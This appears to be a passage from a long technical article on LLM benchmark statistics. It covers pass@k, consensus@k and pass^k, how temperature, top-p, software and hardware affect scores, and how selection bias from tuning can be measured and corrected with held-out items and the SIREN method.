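If a model gets an item right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer soon leads the vote, and consensus@k tends to 100% as $k$ grows. If the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer leads instead, and consensus@k tends to 0%. For the scattered case, the table assumes that no two wrong answers match and that ties are broken at random.

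| Answers (k) | pass@k | consensus@k, scattered mistakes | consensus@k, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% | 32% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 97% | 25% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 15% |

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. At large $k$, consensus@k therefore measures the fraction of items on which the right answer is the model's most common one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the two kinds of item, pass@1 would be 40% and consensus@k would approach 50%.

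How many votes it takes depends on the gap between the right answer and its closest rival. If their probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the right answer's lead after $k$ votes has

$$\text{mean } k(p-q), \qquad \text{variance } k\left[p+q-(p-q)^2\right]$$

If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the most common wrong answer 5% of the time, the correct answer's average lead reaches two standard deviations after 11 votes. If the wrong answer's rate is 35% instead, this takes about 1,200 votes, and a vote among 64 answers would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

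Temperature affects voting too. At temperature 0 the answers are all the same, so a vote changes nothing. If the answer is a single token, a higher temperature narrows the gap in probability between the leading answers but never changes their order, so the same answer wins given enough samples, but more samples are needed. When the model reasons at length before answering, temperature can also change which final answer is most common.

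Voting helps some models more than others, because some repeat their mistakes more consistently. Comparing one model's consensus@64 with another's pass@1 mixes the effect of voting with the difference between the models. Critics accused xAI of making this kind of comparison when it launched Grok 3.

### The best temperature depends on k

The version of Codex that did best at temperature 0.2 on pass@1 and at 0.8 on pass@100 had 679 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An example with two items shows why the best temperature changes. Suppose that at a low temperature the model solves the first item 90% of the time and never solves the second, and that at a high temperature it solves them 60% and 5% of the time. The low temperature wins on pass@1, by 45% to 32.5%. By $k$ = 3 the high temperature is ahead, by 54% to 50%, and at $k$ = 100 it is close to 100% while the low temperature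 is still at 50%. A higher temperature makes the model less accurate on items it usually solves, but this hardly matters when it gets a hundred tries at each.

Chen and colleagues plotted pass@k against $k$ with one curve for each temperature, then found the best temperature for each $k$ from the upper hull, the line along the top of all the curves. The hull is useful to someone who knows how many answers she will draw and can set the temperature to match. But no single temperature achieves the whole hull, because a user at 0.8 gets the best pass@100 but a lower pass@1 than another temperature would give. The hull also has some selection bias. Most of it comes from how well a temperature happens to suit these particular problems, since 200 answers per problem leave little other noise. Comparing one model's hull with another model's curve at a fixed temperature would also favor the first model,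 because only its temperature was tuned for each $k$.

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, adopted the result as a fixed convention. They translated Python programming problems into 18 other languages and tested three models, using temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100. They did not search for the best temperature in each language, so none of their scores could be inflated by picking one that happened to score well. But the fixed values may not suit every model. Chen and colleagues had already found that the best temperatures for Codex-S were 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100.

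CodeGen, one of the three models, had earlier been scored without this convention. Its developers tried three temperatures and published the best pass@1, 18.3%, without saying which temperature produced it. Cassano and colleagues measured 19.2% at temperature 0.2, so the convention did not put CodeGen at a disadvantage, though they had also made small changes to the problems. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they tested early code models that wrote programs without reasoning first.

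### Being right every time

*τ-bench* introduced a measure for work in which every attempt has to succeed. It is written pass^k (read "pass hat k") and is the chance that all $k$ answers to an item are right, averaged over the items. For one item it equals $p^k$, and the unbiased estimator is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With eight correct answers out of ten and $k$ = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22%. The shortcut of raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this kind of shortcut overestimates pass^k on average and underestimates pass@k. Despite its name, the measure that Jiang and colleagues call "reliability@k" is pass@k computed over separate attempts, so one success is enough.

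Models with similar pass@1 scores can have very different pass^k scores. On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues report a pass@1 of 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.4% for Kimi-K3, a gap of nine points. On pass^20 the scores are 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but its pass^20 was only 11%. Some of these pass^20 scores are probably a little too high. With exactly 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved every time, but no whole number of tasks out of 507 gives 17.60%. That suggests the scores were calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes out of 20 a score of 36% when the unbiased estimate is zero.

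The ranking of models can also reverse. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once and the Opus model 17, so Gemini led on pass@8 by 76% to 68%. Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini did so on none, so Opus led on pass^8 by 24% to 0%. Gemini's two-task lead could easily be due to chance, while Opus's six-task lead is less likely to be.

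Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a stricter version to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers drew six answers to every question and estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which is 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the five best of the 18 models:

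| Model | pass@1 | One question, 4 out of 4 | Group of questions, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Repeating the same question lowers these models' scores only a little. Most of the drop comes from requiring success on all four versions of a question. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues trace about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so the final column reflects consistent weaknesses as well as randomness. The errors are also concentrated in certain questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate were the same on every question, it would get 16 out of 16 only 70% of the time instead of 92.4%.

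While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. There is also no human score to compare with the 86%. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers.

Testing several versions of each question solves a problem with pass^k. At temperature 0 a model gives the same answer every time, so its pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. An evaluator could therefore make a model look perfectly consistent by lowering the temperature, even if it fails when someone rewords the question. Kelly and colleagues left the temperature and top-p at each provider's defaults but varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before answering. Raising it from low to high on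 Gemini 4 Carbon added 4.7 points to pass@1 and 17.4 points to the 16-out-of-16 score. The chance of at least one success in 16 was 100% at both levels.

Requiring many successes also makes scores noisier. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is ±1.5 points on pass@1 and ±4.3 points on 16 out of 16. Picking the best of several settings inflates the reported score in proportion to this noise, so the expected overstatement would be about three times as many points on 16 out of 16 as on pass@1, provided the settings' errors were equally correlated on both measures.

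## Experiments that vary temperature, top-p and random seed

To predict selection bias, an evaluator needs to know how much scores vary between runs with identical settings and how much changing the settings really affects them. Published measurements disagree. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that changing temperature alone can move a score by up to 15 points. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) found changes of at most 1.7 points on *QuantEval*, a benchmark of financial tasks. Both results can be right because the studies tested different models on different kinds of questions.

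### Nine reasoning models on competition mathematics

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small open-weight models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Six have about 1.5 billion parameters and three have about 7 billion. Five of the smaller models were made by training the sixth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The benchmarks were AIME'24, AMC'23 (40 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). All the models ran on the same type of machine with the same software and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

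Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models 20 times at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper end can't be a standard deviation if a model answers each problem independently, since even 30 coin tosses have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. The figures probably describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's final results, the standard deviations for these models are 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME'24, 2.7 to 5.7 on AMC'23 and 0.2 to 1.4 on MATH500. A standard deviation of 5 points is therefore typical for a 30-problem test such as AIME'24. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 1.6 points, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks.

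The next experiment varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. A model's average score changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Varying top-p from 0 to 1 in the same steps, with the temperature fixed at 0.8, changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher top-p values generally gave better scores, with no loss of stability.

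Some of these swings must be noise. Suppose a model's runs on AIME'24 have a standard deviation of 5 points and the setting makes no difference. Eleven averages of ten runs each would still differ by about 5 points from best to worst, and the largest such gap among nine models would be about 7 points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point swing from temperature, but it could explain most of an 8-point swing from top-p. Accuracy rose with top-p on all three benchmarks, which is better evidence that top-p matters.

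### Reinforcement-learning gains under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested published models under a common protocol, with ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. They added AIME'25, a newer competition with another 30 problems. These are the average scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and seven models that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning:

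| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the three versions, none beat the original model by more than 2.6 points on AIME'24, and they found no statistically significant improvement. Decoding settings alone probably don't explain the difference, because Open-RS's developers used the same temperature and top-p as DeepSeek's developers. Hochlehnert and colleagues also used different machines and re-ran the original model instead of relying on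 its published score.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks, but the evidence for singling it out is weak. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, and the AIME'25 gain is more than twice its standard error, which counts only noise between runs. They also point out that all the improvements fall within the range of the original model's individual runs. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of single runs, but the gains could still be real. For example, DeepScaleR's average over ten runs is 8.3 points higher than the original model's, a gain of about three standard errors, and still lies inside that range.

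Other kinds of training held up better. Oat-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH500, up from 64.3% for the original model, which had no earlier training on long reasoning. It also gained 7 points on AIME'24 but almost nothing on AIME'25, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting to older problems. OpenThinker-7B, trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, beat the model it started from by about 18 points on both AIME tests.

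### Why other experiments find less sensitivity, or the opposite

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped, but Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that they usually hurt performance. Their experiments compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1.0, mostly on open-weight models from 2024 that do little reasoning before they answer. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the HumanEval programming problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average with sampling. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the experiment, scored only 5.5 points lower with sampling. At temperature 1.5, Llama-3-8B solved few, if any, of the mathematics or programming problems.

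The length of the reasoning probably explains much of this difference. When a model writes a program without reasoning first, one badly chosen token can ruin it. A model that reasons at length may notice the mistake and try again, but greedy decoding can also hurt it more, by trapping it in a loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter and reports 60.6% accuracy at temperature 0 and 65.0% at 0.6. The share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that hit the length limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. Such heavy compression makes loops more likely, so the effect may be smaller in the full model. A compressed 8-billion-parameter version looped almost every time at both temperatures.

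*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on the same engineering problems at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Scores fell at higher temperatures for most models that did not reason first, but rose for gpt-oss-20b when it reasoned at medium effort. Scores for two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. Temperature sweeps of current models mostly use open-weight models like these, because many new commercial models no longer let users set the temperature.

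The size of the test also limits which effects it can detect. In *Query Your Way Out* (2026), raising Qwen3's temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 changed its score on 120 puzzles from 11.7% to 10.8%, a difference of one puzzle. This result rules out a huge effect, but a test this small could easily miss one of several points. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. It interprets the one extra correct answer as a sign that some randomness helps, but the standard error of each score is nearly four points.

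Larger tests can establish that an effect is small. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, using four recent open-weight models. The two main measures of recall changed by less than 0.8 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. This makes sense for recall, since a model that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to produce it by sampling differently.

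Kang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at temperatures 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points on 660 knowledge questions and 0.8 points on 855 calculations. The largest change, 1.7 points, was on a test of writing trading strategies, where it amounts to one strategy out of 60. Three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0.7 varied by twice as much. The measure was also lenient, since it counted any strategy that ran without failing, whether or not it traded as intended. The experiments did not cover temperatures above 0.7.

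How much a model's score varies between runs depends on the difficulty of the items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that marks programming exercises automatically. Each model tried every problem five times with each of two prompts, always at an intended temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Such problems contribute almost nothing to the noise between runs. For a model that passes half the problems, the measured agreement between attempts implies that a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5 if every problem were a coin toss.

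The choice of problems contributes another 4.3 points in that example. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, because of this data noise, even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. With five runs, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. They did not vary the temperature, and they warn that repeated runs might help more at the higher temperatures common in pass@k experiments.

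Difficulty also affects which temperature is best. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, drew about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. They used four open-weight models and tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The chance of solving a question nearly always had a single peak as temperature varied. If greedy decoding gets the question right, the chance starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises; otherwise, it starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls.

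A benchmark score averages these curves, so a flat average can hide large changes on individual questions. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40. At temperature 0.8, it solves each of the 60 questions 90% of the time and each of the 40 questions 15% of the time. The score is 60% at both temperatures. On a harder test with 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 would raise the score from 30% to 37.5%. Whether a model seems sensitive to temperature can therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of questions.

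The table gives the largest change in any model's average score in six of these experiments, including a set of agent tests described below.

| Experiment | Items | Temperatures | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 164 programming problems | 0 and 1.0 | 26.7 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 software repairs | 0 and the recommended value | 15.2 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 30 to 500 mathematics problems | 0 to 1.0 | 15 points |
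| Kang and colleagues | 60 trading strategies | 0 to 0.7 | 1.7 points |
| *Query Your Way Out* | 120 puzzles | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.9 points |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 1,094 factual questions | 0 and 1.0 | 0.8 points |

Gaps between the best and worst runs are harder to compare across experiments, because they grow with the number of runs. If the noise is normal, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations for ten runs and about 5.2 for 128. Song and colleagues ran HumanEval 128 times per model and found gaps of 11 to 28 points. They ran a 3,000-question multiple-choice test 32 times and found gaps of 1 to 3 points. Sampling can't account for all the variation on HumanEval, so something else probably differed between whole runs. Three models had standard deviations above 4.6 points, but independent answers to HumanEval's 164 problems can't produce one above 3.9 points.

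### Noise at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested strategies that may call a model many times per question, for example to explore several possible solutions, and repeated each test 30 times. They compared temperatures 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for a selection of strategies and benchmarks. Average scores barely changed, and the runs varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. Many of these strategies make random choices that the temperature does not control. In one comparison, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so running each once would often rank them wrongly.

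Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found similar noise in coding agents, models that read files, edit code and run programs to complete a task. They ran three models with two kinds of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They used temperature 0 and each developer's recommended temperature, with ten runs per combination. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was often lower than on AIME'24, as expected with 500 tasks, but temperature 0 did not reduce it.

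The randomness starts with tiny rounding differences in the model's calculations, which depend on how the software divides up the work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one ranks first. An agent then issues a different command, gets a different result and continues from there. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

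### Should each model have its own temperature?

The agent experiment supports the advice of Hochlehnert and colleagues to tune the temperature and top-p separately for each model. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents. With R2E-Gym, the agent software its developers used in training, Bjarnason and colleagues measured these scores:

| Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview |
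|---|---|---|
| 0 for both models | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| Recommended value (0.6 and 1.0) | 23.9% | 34.4% |

An evaluator who fixed the temperature at 0 would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse, although it improved the model by 10.5 points at the recommended values. The choice of temperature doesn't always matter this much. Devstral-2, the third model, scored 63.5% at its recommended 0.2 and 63.8% at 0 with the other agent software. But evaluators could only have learned which model was sensitive by trying more than one temperature.

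The objection to tuning on the reported items is that it introduces selection bias. Suppose a model is run ten times on AIME'24 at each of 11 temperatures, with a standard deviation of 5 points per run. If temperature makes no difference, the best average will be about 2.5 points too high. Trying all 121 combinations of 11 temperatures and 11 top-p values raises the bias to about 4 points, if their errors are independent. Neither estimate includes the bias from choosing a setting that happens to suit those 30 problems.

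Hochlehnert and colleagues used tuned settings in their own re-test and do not describe using held-out items to choose them, so their scores may be somewhat too high. The comparison between models is probably less affected because they tuned the original model too, although noisier models gain more from tuning.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* likewise warns that customizing agent software for each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation". It recommends standard software for comparing models and leading commercial products for measuring the most a model can do. Temperature is easier to deal with, because an evaluator can use the same search to find a good value for each model.

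Tuning on held-out items would satisfy both sides, provided the evaluator tries the same values with the same number of runs for every model. DeepSWE-preview would get its temperature of 1.0, and chance results on the reported items would not affect that choice. An evaluator without separate items can use the developers' recommendations, as Bjarnason and colleagues did. Any selection bias in those recommendations could not explain a 15-point difference on a test where runs vary by 1 or 2 points.

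Tuning temperature on separate items only helps if the best temperature carries over to the test. Orly and colleagues give some reason to expect this, since they found that the best temperature depends more on how many answers the evaluator draws than on how hard each question is. The tuning set therefore need not closely match the test's difficulty, but an evaluator who will report pass@100 should still tune for pass@100. The study covers four models, none with more than about 20 billion parameters, and tuning on one subject to test on another would need its own evidence.

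The tuning set can be small when temperature has a large effect on the score. With the simpler agent software, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. If an evaluator ran 100 tasks once at each temperature, noise between runs would give that 11-point difference a standard error of about 3 points, so she would almost always choose correctly. For Devstral-2 she would be choosing almost at random, but the wrong choice would lower the score by only 0.3 points. Tuning on a small set of separate items can therefore prevent the evaluator from using a temperature that greatly lowers a model's score, even if it can't identify the exact best one.

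### Software, machines and providers

Scores also vary for reasons other than decoding settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared six programs for running open-weight models, using the same model files, prompts, graphics processor and greedy decoding. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.09 to 16.6 points. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 78.5% with one program and 61.9% with another, Ollama. Without Ollama, the gap was 4.9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the gaps were between 3 and 9 points.

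Pape and colleagues trace these differences partly to default settings that users can correct and partly to numerical differences between the programs. Most of the programs gave exactly the same GPQA-Diamond score in all twelve runs, because the researchers processed one request at a time. Servers usually process many requests together, which is one reason scores at temperature 0 vary in practice. A score that repeats exactly with one program can still differ by several points with another.

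Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, although noise between runs could account for about half of that. They also compared two evaluation packages. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score was an average of only three runs on 30 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

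An agent's score also depends on its software and the computer it runs on. Epoch AI reports that changing the agent software altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the computers with the most and the fewest resources. An agent can fail a task at any sampling temperature because it runs out of memory or time. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then set limits that did not affect the scores.

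Epoch AI considers the hosting company the biggest source of variation for open-weight models. It tested several models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs each. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and others rejected requests because of traffic limits. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published results. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, so gpt-oss scored the same on Bedrock at all three effort levels. Newer models had more problems than established ones.

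These differences create another opportunity for selection. Epoch AI says evaluators often have to try several providers before they can reproduce a developer's published score. This helps them find faulty services, but it also favours providers whose results happen to match that score. If a lucky choice of temperature inflated the published score, the evaluators' score may be inflated too.

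## Selection bias measured on real benchmarks, and methods that correct it

The simplest way to remove selection bias is to choose a setting on some of the test items and report its score on the rest. Luck on the first group doesn't affect the score on the second, so the reported score is right on average no matter how many settings the evaluator tried. The drawback is that both groups are smaller than the full test.

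### Choosing on some items and reporting on others

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tried this with temperature. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write two programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems at each of 18 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8. They repeatedly split the problems, using 100 to narrow the list to ten temperatures and keeping the other 64 for reporting. The temperature with the best score on those 64 problems beat a reference score, close to the average of all ten, by 2.6 to 2.7 points. When they instead chose the temperature on one part of the 64 problems and scored it on the rest, its average score was within 0.2 points of the reference, so nearly all of the best temperature's lead was luck. The experiment covers only one model, and the splits all reuse the same 164 problems.

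It also shows that splitting a small test can make individual estimates less accurate. Individual held-out scores missed the reference by 4.2 points on average, because each came from only part of a 64-problem set. The winner's score on all 64 problems was biased, but it missed by only 2.6 to 2.7 points.

On the 30-item coin-toss test from earlier, a single run estimates performance on new questions with a standard error of 9.1 points. If the evaluator chooses a setting on half the items and reports its score on the other 15, the standard error rises to 12.9 points. She is also less likely to choose the best setting, because she has fewer items to compare them on. Suppose the true scores of ten settings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and noise on the full test also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected real gain over the average setting is 3.3 points if she chooses on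 the full test and 2.7 if she chooses on half of it.

Repeating the split many times and averaging the held-out scores recovers some of the lost precision, because each item contributes to the reported score in some of the splits. In the temperature experiment, this reduced the average error from 4.2 points to 1.9. With a fixed list of temperatures, it needs no extra answers from the model, since the evaluator only regroups the ones she has. However, different splits may favour different temperatures, and the average then estimates the model's score when she picks the best temperature on half the items, which is slightly different from estimating its score at 0.7.

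### Why held-out items wear out

Held-out items prevent selection bias only if nobody uses them to make decisions. Suppose an evaluator picks a temperature using one half of a test, gets a disappointing score on the held-out half, then tries some new top-p values and checks the held-out half again. If she publishes the best of ten such checks, she has used the held-out half to select her settings, and her score is biased upward like any other best of ten.

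The bias can be larger if each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine-learning competitions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits random answer sheets and sees the score of each. She discards those that score below 50% and answers each question by majority vote of the rest. On a test of 500 yes/no questions, 100 random sheets are enough for the vote to score about 60%, while the best single sheet would score only about 56%. The vote would still get 50% on new questions, because the scores gave her information only about the answers to this test.

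Tuning the temperature, then top-p, then the voting rule on the same items is a milder version of the same process. The self-rewriting systems that Hu and Tang tested also repeatedly used the same few items.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants learn. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point, a contestant can receive at most about 100 new scores, however many entries she submits. This keeps her best announced score close to its true value, but provides little information about her other entries.

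Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a related method in *The Reusable Holdout*. The evaluator submits a setting and receives its score on the tuning items if its held-out score is similar. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, she receives the held-out score with random noise added. The method allows only a limited number of these disclosures. Both methods need someone to keep the held-out answers from the person doing the tuning. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own computers already has the answers, so it would have to enforce the limits on itself.

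It is less clear how much harm benchmark reuse has done in practice. Hardt (2025) describes the worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time by building models that exploit quirks of the data. The Stanford AIMS Lab points to an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who tested existing models on new, harder items for a familiar task. Scores fell, but the models kept almost the same order. Because the new items were harder, we can't infer from the drop how much reuse had inflated earlier scores. The stable order suggests that reuse had little effect on the ranking of models. The ranking of temperatures could be less stable, because two temperatures may differ by much less than two models do.

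### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for reporting a score after an automatic search. The search can cover instructions, worked examples, decoding settings or whole programs built around a model. SIREN starts once the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of configurations that the search kept, and take a pool of items that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
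3. Measure each configuration's accuracy on the scoring half and turn these accuracies into weights, with more weight for better configurations.
4. Compute the weighted average of the configurations' accuracies on the held-out half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights come from a softmax, the same kind of formula that turns logits into token probabilities:

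$$w_k = \frac{\exp(a_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the accuracy of configuration $k$ on the scoring half, between 0 and 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best configuration and is unrelated to the model's sampling temperature. The result estimates the average performance from picking a configuration at random with these probabilities.

This soft selection makes confidence intervals easier to calculate. When two configurations are nearly tied, moving a few items between the halves can switch the winner, and the usual formulas don't account for the variation this adds. In simulations with two configurations and 500 items, nominal 95% intervals for a method that always picked the winner contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft selection, the intervals contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

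To get the interval, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the final score, both directly through the held-out accuracies and indirectly through the weights. It then randomly reweights the items 2,000 times and records how much the score changes. This form of bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reusing the observed data, doesn't require running the search again.

An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score does not correct for selection bias, because its centre is too high. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 equally good configurations on 500 items. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time and otherwise lay entirely above it.

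Trying more configurations for one system than for another can also create a false ranking. In another simulation, two systems were equally good, but one system's score was the best of 50 configurations and the other's was the best of three. The first system scored higher 94% of the time, compared with 48% when both scores were the best of three.

### How much of the winner's lead was luck

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 open-weight models and two tuners, random search and DSPy, a program that automatically improves prompts. Each tuner ran with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, for a total of 176 combinations across the two subjects. The tuners searched over prompts and programs instead of temperatures. The table shows how far each reporting method's average score was from the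 reference, in percentage points.

| Questions and tuner | Winner, scored on the items used to pick it | Winner, scored on held-out halves | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Against the reference used in the experiments, the winners' scores look inflated by 1.0 to 3.1 points, while SIREN's are almost exactly right. This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference is the value that SIREN's own rule would give over a very large number of splits. The experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. If one prompt scores 25% and another 35%, the better one gets only about 10% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the score of any prompt that really is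 better than average will look inflated.

In one of the 176 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with random search and the smallest budget, the winning prompt scored 32.4% and the reference scored 21.3%. Choosing the prompt on one half of the data and scoring it on the other still gave an average of 32.3%, so almost all of the 11-point gap was a real advantage. A customer would use the winning prompt, so 21.3% would badly understate the score she could expect.

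An appendix to the paper instead compares each method with its own target. By this measure, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, compared with 1.85 points against the common reference. The 0.22 is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues treated each prompt's score on the full set of items as its true score. They redrew the items 10,000 times, picked the winner each time and looked up its score on the full set. The 0.22 is the highest full-set score minus the average of those looked-up scores. It reflects how often a redraw picks a worse prompt, but it leaves out any luck in the highest full-set score itself.

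Under the normal approximation from earlier, this calculation would find roughly 29% of the overstatement if all the prompts were truly equal, and roughly half if they differed a great deal. A result of 0.22 points therefore suggests an actual overstatement of 0.4 to 0.8 points.

In the table, the winner scored on average 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on the items used to pick it than on held-out halves. This gap probably exaggerates the overstatement, because using only half the items to pick a winner leads to worse picks. Under the same approximation, the gap is 1 to 1.5 times the true overstatement, which again gives roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. More than half of the apparent 1.85-point bias was therefore a real advantage of the winning prompts.

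The claim that reporting the winner's score leads to wrong decisions also depends on the choice of reference. Against SIREN's reference, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, while SIREN was right in 167. When the appendix compared each method with its own target, both were right in 165.

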